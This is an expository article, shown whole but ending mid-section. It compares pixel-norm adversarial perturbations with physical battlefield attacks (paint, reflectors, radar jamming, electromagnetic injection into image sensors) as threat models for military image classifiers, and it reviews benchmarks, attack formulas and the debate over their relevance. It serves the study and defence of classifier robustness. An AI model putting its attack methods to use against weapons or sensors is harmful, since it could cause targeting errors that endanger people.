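# Pixel-Norm Perturbations and Physical Battlefield Attacks as Threat Models for Military Image Classifiers

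## What a threat model is and how pixel limits define one

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as tank, truck or bus. Developers usually test a classifier on randomly drawn images that were kept out of its training. If a classifier meant for a weapon labels 95% of those images correctly, that score measures its accuracy on scenes that nobody arranged to mislead it. In war, the enemy chooses how its vehicles look and where they stand, and may make those choices to mislead the classifier. Someone therefore has to decide what kind of enemy to test against before stating how reliable the weapon is in the worst case.

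Most academic research assumes an attacker who can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount. This assumption comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. A battlefield opponent normally cannot change the pixels, but can use paint, nets, heaters and decoys. Some critics conclude that pixel tests are irrelevant to weapons. Others see failures on these tests as a symptom of a more general fragility. A third view holds that both kinds of attack matter less than ordinary deception, which means camouflage, concealment, disguise or decoys made without computing anything about the classifier.

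### From the vehicle to the label

A camera records the light reflected from a vehicle as a grid of numbers, called pixels. A thermal camera records emitted heat instead. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path, so its pixels depend on how surfaces return radio waves, not on their colour. Software may crop or rescale the image before the classifier scores each label and returns the one with the highest score.

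Many military tasks need a detector, which has to find objects before naming them. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector as returning a box around each object, with a class and a confidence score. An attacker can make a detector miss a tank altogether, but a simple classifier always returns some label, so the attacker has to make that label wrong.

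An attacker can intervene at several points in this chain. Crews can repaint a vehicle, drape a net over it or park it so that the sensor has an awkward look angle, or viewing direction. They can also interfere between vehicle and sensor with smoke, projected light or false radar signals. These are all physically realizable attacks, meaning that they change objects or signals in the world, which the sensor then records. The attack must still work after that recording. Wang and colleagues point out that a printed pattern loses some colour accuracy in the printer, and that lighting, shadow and rotation then distort it further.

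A pixel attacker edits the pixel values after the sensor captures the image and before the classifier processes it, so the classifier receives the edits intact. On a weapon, that would normally require access to its software or data link.

### What the attacker wants, knows and is able to do

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) justifies writing one down on the scientific ground that a claim of robustness must be falsifiable. If a developer calls a classifier "robust" without specifying an attacker, the claim is either untestable or trivially refuted, since an attacker without limits could swap the picture of a tank for a picture of a tree. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly includes the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge among the main categories of its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine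 learning.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) divides attackers' goals into two broad kinds. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any error, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the model makes a particular one. A tank crew trying to survive needs only a wrong label, such as "truck" or "barn". An enemy who wants the weapon to strike a civilian bus needs the classifier to label the bus "tank", which is usually harder to achieve.

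An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access (full knowledge of the model) to black-box access (no knowledge of its internals). Black-box attackers in the research literature can often still query the model by submitting images and observing the labels. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" level for attackers who also lack direct access to the model. An army facing an unfamiliar missile probably starts near that level, unless it has captured one or stolen the software. It can still mount an optimized attack, which uses a pattern computed to cause errors in a particular model or a stand-in for it. If the army has only a stand-in, it depends on transfer, which means that an attack computed on one model also works against another.

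Researchers nonetheless test mostly with white-box access, because it permits the strongest attacks and therefore measures a defence most accurately. This is a sensible default for a worst-case estimate, because a weapon that is reliable only while its model stays secret can become unreliable once someone steals the model.

The action space is the set of all moves a threat model allows the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues also ask what the attacker starts from and who moves first. In the usual pixel test, the attacker must start from a given test-set image and computes the attack against a model the developer has already fixed. This order favours the attacker, because a developer who moved second could collect samples of the attack and retrain on them. In war, either side could move first. An army may, for example, keep a paint scheme for years while its opponent updates the software. Although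 the rules of the usual pixel test are exact, Gilmer and colleagues doubt that it corresponds to any specific security problem.

### Measuring a change in pixels

Write a grey image as a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per pixel, where 0 is black and 1 is white. An attacker adds a list of changes $\delta$, and the classifier receives $x+\delta$. A norm is a rule that turns the whole list of changes into one size. Three are in common use:

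$$\|\delta\|_0=\text{number of pixels with }\delta_i\neq 0,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts the altered pixels. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. A norm-bounded perturbation is a change whose size, under the chosen norm, stays within a fixed limit called the perturbation limit, epsilon or $\varepsilon$. Digital images commonly store brightness in steps from 0 to 255. The most common benchmark setting is an L-infinity limit of 8/255, so each pixel can change by up to eight steps in either direction.

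If every pixel in a uniform mid-grey image of 100 by 100 pixels changes by 8/255, the change has an L-infinity size of 8/255, or 0.031, an L2 size of $\sqrt{10{,}000\times(8/255)^2}$, or 3.14, and an L0 size of 10,000. If instead only a square of 10 by 10 pixels changes, from grey to black, the L0 size drops to 100, but the L2 size rises to 5 and the L-infinity size to 0.5, about sixteen times the usual limit of 8/255. That limit therefore allows a faint pattern across the whole image but excludes a black square covering one hundredth of it. It also excludes most adversarial patches, which are visible printed or painted patterns confined to one area and designed to cause errors.

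The first argument for a small epsilon was based on sensor precision. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) observed that an image with 8 bits per pixel discards all differences below 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier has no good reason to change its answer over differences that small. A limit of 8/255 is well above that threshold, so it needs another justification. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) offered one, that the permitted changes should produce images that look alike to people.

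Epsilon must also be small enough for the original label to remain true. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier could then tell a tank from a truck.

### The standard attack and the two accuracies

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters $\theta$, to reduce a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$. The loss is high when the network gives little weight to the correct label $y$. The standard attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss as large as possible:

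$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

For a large network nobody can expect to solve this exactly, so attackers approximate. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a one-step method. It computes, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening would raise the loss, and then moves every pixel by the full epsilon in the harmful direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

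Mądry and colleagues preferred projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps of this kind. After each step, it brings any pixel that has changed by more than epsilon back within the limit. They restarted it from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based method would do much better.

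Such faint changes work partly because their effects add up across pixels. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$, changing each of the $n$ pixels by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the sum by $\varepsilon mn$, which is about $314m$ for the 100 by 100 image. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically shift the sum by only about $3m$ if the weights are of similar size. Deep networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same effect to appear.

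Two measures of performance follow. Let $f(x)$ be the label that the classifier returns for $x$, let $N$ be the number of test images, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Average accuracy is

$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

and robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after the attacker has made the best move the threat model allows, is

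$$A_\varepsilon=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

Because the second formula takes a minimum, an image counts as an error if even one permitted change fools the classifier, however many others would have failed. Robust accuracy can never exceed average accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged is permitted. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is only an upper bound on the true value, because a better search may find errors that the first one missed.

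### Where the test came from and where it stands

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues picked a wrong label and looked for the smallest L2 change to an image that would make the network return it. On handwritten digits, optimized changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Examples computed on one model also caused error rates of between 2% and 87% in others.

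Goodfellow and colleagues then made adversarial training practical. This method trains a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly. It cut one digit classifier's error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more.

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula, in which the developer picks the parameters that minimize the loss after the attacker has maximized it:

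$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

They tested their network on CIFAR-10, a set of very small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, ships and trucks. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Under a white-box attack with epsilon at 8/255, its accuracy fell to 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. When they computed the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy instead, the original network scored 64.2%, or 86.0% if the copy had been trained only on unaltered images. Epsilon was the same throughout, so a robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's level of access.

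CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has remained the standard benchmark. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests submitted models with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. In April 2026, its reference model with ordinary training had an accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The leading model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), scored 93.68% and 73.71% on the same measures. Another model had reached 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%.

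Like that reference network, other ordinary models collapse under attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compared many image classifiers, used a milder attack in its main tests because AutoAttack pushed nearly every model without adversarial training below 10% accuracy.

Protection reduces ordinary performance. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Their accuracy averaged 87.49%, which was 7.59 points below that of ordinary models with the same or a similar design, and their robust accuracy averaged 53.44%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the best robust accuracy was 62.12% at a limit of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit.

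Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models. Researchers still use the test, however. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) reports 50.45% at 8/255 for a small network trained with a form of adversarial training that takes little compute.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however large the models and datasets become. They then showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy would also be about 90%, because the attack had changed what the picture seemed to show in roughly one image in ten. On images this small,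 a limit of 8/255 does not always preserve the original label, so a fair maximum for the benchmark is nearer 90% than 100%. The researchers calculate that reaching human performance with present methods would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end AI chips.

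## The argument that pixel limits describe no real enemy

Research on small pixel changes began as a study of how neural networks behave, and many researchers later justified it on security grounds. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would have to keep their changes that small. They found the same restriction in well over fifty papers on defences and concluded that these papers mostly studied "toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern. Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, had helped to start this line of research and disagreed with part of the paper.

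The argument has several premises. Real attackers do not need changes that nobody can notice, and pixel norms measure noticeability poorly anyway. Attackers who ignore the norm have easier ways to cause errors, and a defence that reduces accuracy on ordinary images makes some of those ways easier still. For weapons, a further premise is that an enemy who can edit the pixels is already inside the system and could do something worse.

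### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what each attacker's input must preserve. They do not require an adversarial example to resemble an ordinary image.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright filter |
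| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and watchful guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Someone other than the attacker chooses the starting image only in the first two rows. In the other three, the attacker can build an input from scratch. Limits on what an attacker can physically make can apply to any row.

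A tank crew hiding from a classifier fits the content-constrained row best. The tank must still work, but the crew chooses where to park it, which side faces the sensor and what covers it. If an operator checks the image before the weapon fires, the scene must also look innocent to a person. With or without an operator, the crew doesn't have to stay close to a given photograph.

### The search for an attacker who must stay invisible

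Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attacker would need to make a changed image indistinguishable from the original, and found none. Subtlety often helps an attacker, who may be able to deny the attack or use it for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker whose invisible change fails can try a visible one or start from a different image. A threat model that requires changes to be invisible therefore leaves out moves that a real attacker would make.

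The argument rests on a failed search for a real enemy bound by pixel limits, so one good counterexample would defeat it. There is no obvious military counterexample. People judge whether a change is visible by comparing two pictures, and an operator looking at an enemy vehicle normally has only one. An analyst who has yesterday's image of the same site might notice fresh paint, but would not find every change of more than eight brightness steps suspicious.

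The case for subtlety is even weaker with radar. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated metal reflectors placed on and around a target to mislead a radar classifier. They point out that people find SAR images hard to interpret, so defenders rely more on software and attackers have less need to hide changes from human eyes. They add that a perturbation with a small norm may still produce an image that violates the physics of radar.

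### Changes that norms misjudge

Even if an attacker did need to keep a picture looking the same, a norm would be a poor way to enforce this. In the grey image of 100 by 100 pixels from earlier, changing every pixel by the usual limit of 8/255, or 0.031, gives an L2 size of 3.14.

If a crew paints a patch that covers 500 pixels, one twentieth of the picture, and changes each by 0.5, the L2 size of the change is $\sqrt{500\times 0.5^2}$, or 11.2, and the L-infinity size is 0.5, sixteen times the limit. A person sees the same vehicle with a patch on it.

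Shifting the whole picture is an even clearer case. Suppose the vehicle is a white rectangle, 40 pixels wide and 20 high, on a black background, and the picture moves one pixel to the right. The 20 pixels along the rectangle's left edge turn black, and the 20 just beyond its right edge turn white. Forty pixels have changed by 1, so the L2 size of the change is $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3, and the L-infinity size is 1. Softer edges would reduce the L-infinity size, but it is close to 1 for any sharp-edged image. Hardly anyone would notice the shift, and a slight camera movement would produce it by accident.

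Raising epsilon does not solve the problem. A limit of 0.5 would allow the patch, but would also let the attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey. A limit of 1 would allow the shift and every other possible image, including a photograph of a truck. No L-infinity limit can allow a sharp-edged tank to move by one pixel and also forbid replacing the tank. The L2 norm has a similar fault. Gilmer and colleagues show a set of pictures at the same L2 distance from an original, some of which look almost identical to it while others look badly damaged.

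Recent work extends this complaint to certified defences, which mathematically guarantee that no change within a stated norm can alter the label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, warn that such guarantees may amount to "security theater". The four authors, one of whom works at DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, note that norm-based guarantees are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts, and that an attacker can evade a guarantee by using a different norm. On the 100 by 100 image, for example, a guarantee against every L2 change up to 1 covers changes to the whole picture only up to 0.01 per pixel, a third of the usual L-infinity limit. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the original label was right, so if an enemy has already disguised a tank as a truck, the system may certify "truck".

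Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but they expect users to mistake a narrow guarantee for a broad one and neglect other precautions. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a software tool for robustness testing, also lists reliance on a single norm among the structural faults of current evaluation, because real adversaries combine several kinds of change.

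### Knocking over the stop sign

Papers on pixel attacks have often cited the example of a self-driving car that misreads a subtly altered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker who wants a crash could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Either attack takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing signs whether or not anyone attacks its classifier. They make the same argument about other popular examples. A driver who wants to avoid speeding fines, for instance, can buy a spray that makes the number plate unreadable in photographs, even to a human reviewer.

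The military equivalent would be to throw a tarpaulin over the tank. The comparison is fair for an army that wants to hide something, but less so for one that wants a weapon to strike a civilian bus. That army needs the classifier to give the bus a specific wrong label, which knocking things over does not produce, although a physical disguise might.

Some attackers need only submit unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack. Users of a phone app that identifies hot dogs fooled it this way with a granola bar and a traffic cone. The attack works on any classifier that makes errors, and many defences against pixel changes raise the error rate on unaltered inputs. In Bunzel's averages for the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, ordinary models misclassify about 4.9% of unaltered images and defended models about 12.5%. If each attempt is an independent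 draw, the attacker needs about 20 attempts on average against an ordinary model and 8 against a defended one.

An army in the field would struggle to use this method deliberately, because it rarely learns which of its vehicles the enemy's software misclassified. It could do so if it captured a missile's camera and classifier and drove its own vehicles past them until it found a view that the classifier got wrong. Even without such feedback, extra errors on unaltered vehicles spare some of them with no effort from the army.

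### Goodfellow's dissent

The paper's main text suggests that a classifier that errs over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagrees in a separate subsection, arguing that a randomly drawn test set does not reflect the conditions a deployed model will face and that the volume of errors usually does not matter. In his view, security depends on whether errors are easy to find, recur reliably and appear in many models at once. The one-step attack, for example, picks out a single altered version of each image. Together these points have no volume, yet an undefended network nearly always misclassifies them. An attacker can exploit such errors far more predictably than scattered ones.

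Goodfellow therefore proposes to weigh accuracy with and without an attacker according to how often attackers will appear. Let a defence lower ordinary accuracy by $c$ points and raise accuracy under attack by $g$ points. If attackers are present in a share $p$ of cases, the defence pays when

$$p\,g>(1-p)\,c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

In an example that the paper reproduces from earlier work, one defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice, however often attackers were present. Bunzel's averages imply a threshold of about 12%, since defended models lose 7.59 points of accuracy on unattacked images and gain about 53 points under attack over ordinary models, which score close to zero there. The leading model on the list in April 2026 was only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary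 reference model and 73.7 points more robust, so its threshold is about 1.5%.

The loss of ordinary accuracy is thus a weaker objection now than in 2018, at least on this benchmark. But the calculation assumes that every attacker uses the pixel attack. If attackers use paint instead, the gain $g$ must be measured in a test with paint, and it could be zero.

### A defended digit classifier outside its limit

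Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that were not bound by the norm limit. They used a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits despite L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Many researchers had tried to break this defence within that limit, and none had succeeded.

The new attack could make any change, however conspicuous, that left the digit readable. The researchers counted every pixel brighter than 0.7, and every pixel within two steps of one, as part of the digit and left those pixels unchanged. The attack could set the remaining background pixels to any value, and it reduced accuracy to 0%. A second attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It used no knowledge of the network's parameters, design or training data, and needed a median of 6 queries to find an error.

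The authors were not surprised, since nobody had designed the defence for such changes. They also conclude that the changes are so large that any norm limit that included them would also include pictures of other digits, so better defences within norm limits are unlikely ever to help against this attack.

Neither attack transfers directly to a battlefield. The first sets each background pixel exactly, which no army can do to a field. The second relies on repeated attempts. If every line had the same chance of success, a median of 6 would imply a chance of about one in nine per line, which is poor protection for a crew that gets one try. But a battlefield classifier can also depend on parts of the picture that have nothing to do with the object, and an army can change the ground around a vehicle more freely than the vehicle itself. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports that ground clutter noticeably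 influences the labels that radar target classifiers give, and describes an attack that distorts the background more than the target.

### Who could edit a weapon's pixels?

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) applied the critique to military systems in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. They imagined US forces searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted signals. To alter the pixels, the enemy would have to enter the US network and intercept the images before they reached the classifier. An enemy with that access could also launch "more-destructive attacks". The researchers therefore assumed that the enemy would have to use stickers, paint and reflectors instead.

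They did not assess attacks delivered through the network, so this part of their argument is an assumption. They also used digital pixel edits in many of their own experiments, as a best case for the enemy.

Smith and Ingram (2025), of the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, make much the same point in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. They write that for an attacker with access to a system, ordinary cyberattacks on its AI are often more practical than computed perturbations. The attacker could change the model's parameters, slow it down or flood its users with false alarms. On this view, pixel attacks are mainly a problem for network security. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), on US Air Force systems, describes strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against many,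 and probably most, adversarial attacks.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that an intruder who could do worse would do so. An intruder who shuts down a video feed reveals the intrusion at once, whereas one who makes the software mistake tanks for trucks may go unnoticed for months. The RAND team acknowledges that subtle manipulation would help an intruder stay in the network, and Smith and Ingram observe that cyberattackers are starting to manipulate what AI systems report.

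Even so, staying hidden does not require the intruder to keep changes within 8/255. The intruder could paste in yesterday's picture of an empty field, which would look innocent despite being an enormous change in any norm. Small edits would be more convenient with live video from a moving aircraft, where a pasted scene has to stay consistent from frame to frame. This is probably the closest there is to a military case for the pixel-based threat model, but even here the attacker does not have to keep the changes small.

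An intruder may also control only the link between camera and classifier. *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (Moon, An and Song, 2021) studies an attacker who intercepts and alters pictures that people upload to the web. If a drone sends its video to a classifier on the ground, an enemy on the radio link would be in a similar position. That enemy could alter or block pictures but not touch the software, so the objection that an attacker with pixel access could do worse is weaker here. Encryption that also detects tampering should stop the attack, and a missile that carries its own classifier has no such link to intercept. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes that JPEG compression can also erase subtle perturbations, although this would not help if the intruder alters the pictures after decompression.

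Attacks on sensors challenge this argument more directly because they change pixel values without any access to the network. The wiring between an image sensor and its processor can act as an antenna. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, aimed radio waves of 25 to 100 MHz at such a cable and corrupted the pictures without touching hardware or software. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, produced bands of false colour that caused object detectors to make serious errors. The usual integrity checks do not detect the interference because it occurs before the picture becomes digital data.

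Changing pixels therefore does not always require entry to the network. But these attacks do not resemble the benchmark. They produce visible specks and coloured stripes, not a faint computed pattern, and in the 2026 experiments the antenna was between 5 and 20 centimetres from the target. The same researchers detected the interference by monitoring pixels that the sensor's maker had covered to keep out light, where any unusual brightness indicates an attack. A pattern across the whole picture would have to disturb every row of pixels. If the attacker has a 90% chance of escaping notice in each row, and rows are independent, the chance of escaping in 50 rows is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

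Radar may give an attacker another way to alter the input, since a jammer sends false signals straight into the receiver. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) designed a computed pattern to match what jamming could produce and limited its energy. A limit on the size of the change could have a physical basis here, because a jammer has limited power, but it would have to be derived from that power rather than from what people can see. They claim that the method has potential for physical use, but not that it has worked against a real radar.

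### The norm as a way of knowing the right answer

Pixel limits also have a defence that does not depend on a real enemy. Testing a classifier on a new image requires knowing the correct label. If a photograph shows a tank, so does every image that differs from it by a tiny amount, so a computer can search billions of these images without a person labelling any of them. Gilmer and colleagues accept this use of pixel limits as legitimate, but note that it covers only a minute part of the space of possible images and that the rest is difficult to evaluate automatically. Field trials also provide labels easily, because the testers know which vehicle they parked in front of the camera.

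According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his 2014 co-authors had always meant the norm-bounded problem as a toy problem, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best solutions didn't seem to carry over, so Gilmer and colleagues recommended presenting this work as a contribution to machine learning and not to security. Goodfellow added that such basic research might still matter for security later.

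Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) largely make that defence in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They call resistance to norm-bounded changes "necessary" but "not sufficient" for robustness, and note that the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. They argue that if researchers cannot solve a problem with exact rules, there is little hope of solving vaguer ones. They also ask authors to state whether a paper studies a real security weakness or aims at scientific understanding, which is close to what the critics had asked for.

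Others defend pixel attacks as a starting point for more realistic ones. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) concedes that real-world attackers can rarely modify a model's input, but calls digital attacks the basis for physical ones. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) treats single-pixel attacks as a way to probe a model's sensitivity, not as a direct threat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, go further and take models' failures on adversarial examples as evidence of a deep mismatch between machine and human perception, whoever the attacker is.

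Robustness within the pixel limit is necessary for security against an attacker who can make every change the limit allows, such as someone who can upload any digital image that keeps its content. A tank crew can make changes far outside the limit but cannot raise or lower each pixel by eight steps at will. A robust accuracy of 0% or 100% therefore would not prove whether the crew can fool the classifier. Connecting robust accuracy to the crew's chances of success requires evidence about why networks fail.

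## The argument that small-change failures still reveal fragility

Some researchers defend pixel tests as a way to diagnose a classifier, without claiming that any enemy edits pixels. If a change too faint to see can alter the label, the classifier has probably learned something other than what a tank looks like, and may fail in other ways. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call resistance to norm-bounded changes a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. They connect it to "conceptual soundness", meaning that a model relies on features people would accept as reasons for the label. In their illustration, one model recognizes a dog from the dog itself, while another has learned to associate tennis balls with dogs and mislabels a cat. A tank classifier could make the same kind of mistake by relying on churned mud.

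The defence of small-change tests rests on four claims: failures on slightly altered images are a symptom of errors in ordinary noise; these failures show that the classifier relies on features people do not use; limits on pixel changes allow exact measurement; and a classifier that fails against a weak attacker must also fail against a stronger one.

### Why errors lie so close

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that we should expect harmful small changes to exist for any classifier that sometimes errs on noisy images. Gilmer had also led the critique of pixel limits a year earlier.

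Treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Gaussian noise of scale $s$ adds an independent random number, with standard deviation $s$, to each value. Suppose that a flat boundary at distance $d$ separates the clean image from the region where the classifier errs. A noisy copy lands in that region only if the noise carries it at least $d$ towards the boundary. The part of the noise that points in this one direction is itself Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, so the error rate $p$ and the distance are related by

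$$p=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d=s\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$, the normal quantile, reverses it.

An error rate of 1% puts the boundary at a distance of $2.33s$, however many pixels the image has. The typical length of the noise is $s\sqrt{n}$ for an image with $n$ values, so it grows with the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel, which gives typical noise a length of $388s$, about 167 times the distance to the nearest error. Random noise is spread over 150,528 directions, so it hardly moves the image towards the boundary, whereas an attacker can change the image in that direction alone.

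If $s$ is 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.233. A change of that length, spread evenly over the picture, alters each value by about 0.15 of a brightness step, while the usual benchmarks allow four or eight steps. To double the distance to the boundary, the error rate in noise must fall from 1% to less than 2 in a million. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images, and it still got 22.5% of new images wrong at a noise scale of 0.15.

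Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so the researchers checked the formula against several of them. For each test image, they found the noise scale at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. Noise of scale 0.08 caused an ImageNet network to label a photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to that boundary, and a targeted attack found such an error at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, so the formula gives only the rough scale of the distance.

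With a curved boundary, the nearest error can be farther from the clean image or closer to it than the error rate on noisy copies suggests. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere inside a ball centred on the clean image and wrong everywhere outside it. For 1% of noisy copies to fall outside, the ball needs a radius of about $390s$, so the nearest error is about as far away as the noisy copies are. A thin spike of errors can come very close to the image yet contain almost no noisy copies.

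The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality still supports part of the argument. If a classifier's error rate $p$ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies of an image lie within $s\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. A flat boundary is the best case for the defender. The theorem applies to noisy images and does not establish how close the clean image is to an error, but a camera working in poor light produces only noisy images.

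Ford and colleagues also found an exception. Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit network, which Gilmer's group had defeated by altering the background, had become resistant to small changes but did no better on noisy images.

### Noise, fog and compression

If near errors and noise errors usually come from the same weakness, reducing one should reduce the other. To test this, Ford and colleagues ran their networks on a benchmark of 15 kinds of image damage at five levels of severity. Adversarial training raised the average score but lowered the scores for fog and low contrast. At the most severe level of contrast damage, the ordinary network scored 85.7% and the adversarially trained one 55.3%. Haze and smoke are common on battlefields, so a developer who measured only robustness to small pixel changes could make a weapon's classifier less accurate in the conditions where it has to work.

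Another of their results supports the diagnosis of fragility without involving an attacker. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images labelled 57% of very noisy pictures correctly. After JPEG compression, which changed the same pictures in ways people can hardly see, it labelled 10% correctly. A classifier that receives compressed video from a drone could have the same problem.

This evidence makes the pixel test a reasonable warning sign for ordinary networks, but it also suggests a test that needs less computation. Ford and colleagues recommend that developers measure errors under noise and other damage directly, since finding the exact distance to the nearest error is intractable in general. They found that several published defences, which had only made errors harder for standard attacks to find, did not reduce errors under noise either, so a noise test could have exposed them early.

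### Features that people do not use

The noise argument explains how near the errors are, but not what the network responds to when it makes them. The earlier weighted-sum example suggests that the network adds up many weak clues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this as the clearest reason why adversarial examples are not just numerical accidents. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) went further and argued that many of these clues are real patterns in the training images, though people cannot see them.

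They define a feature as any function $h$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and features scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,h(x)\big]>0,\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,h(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

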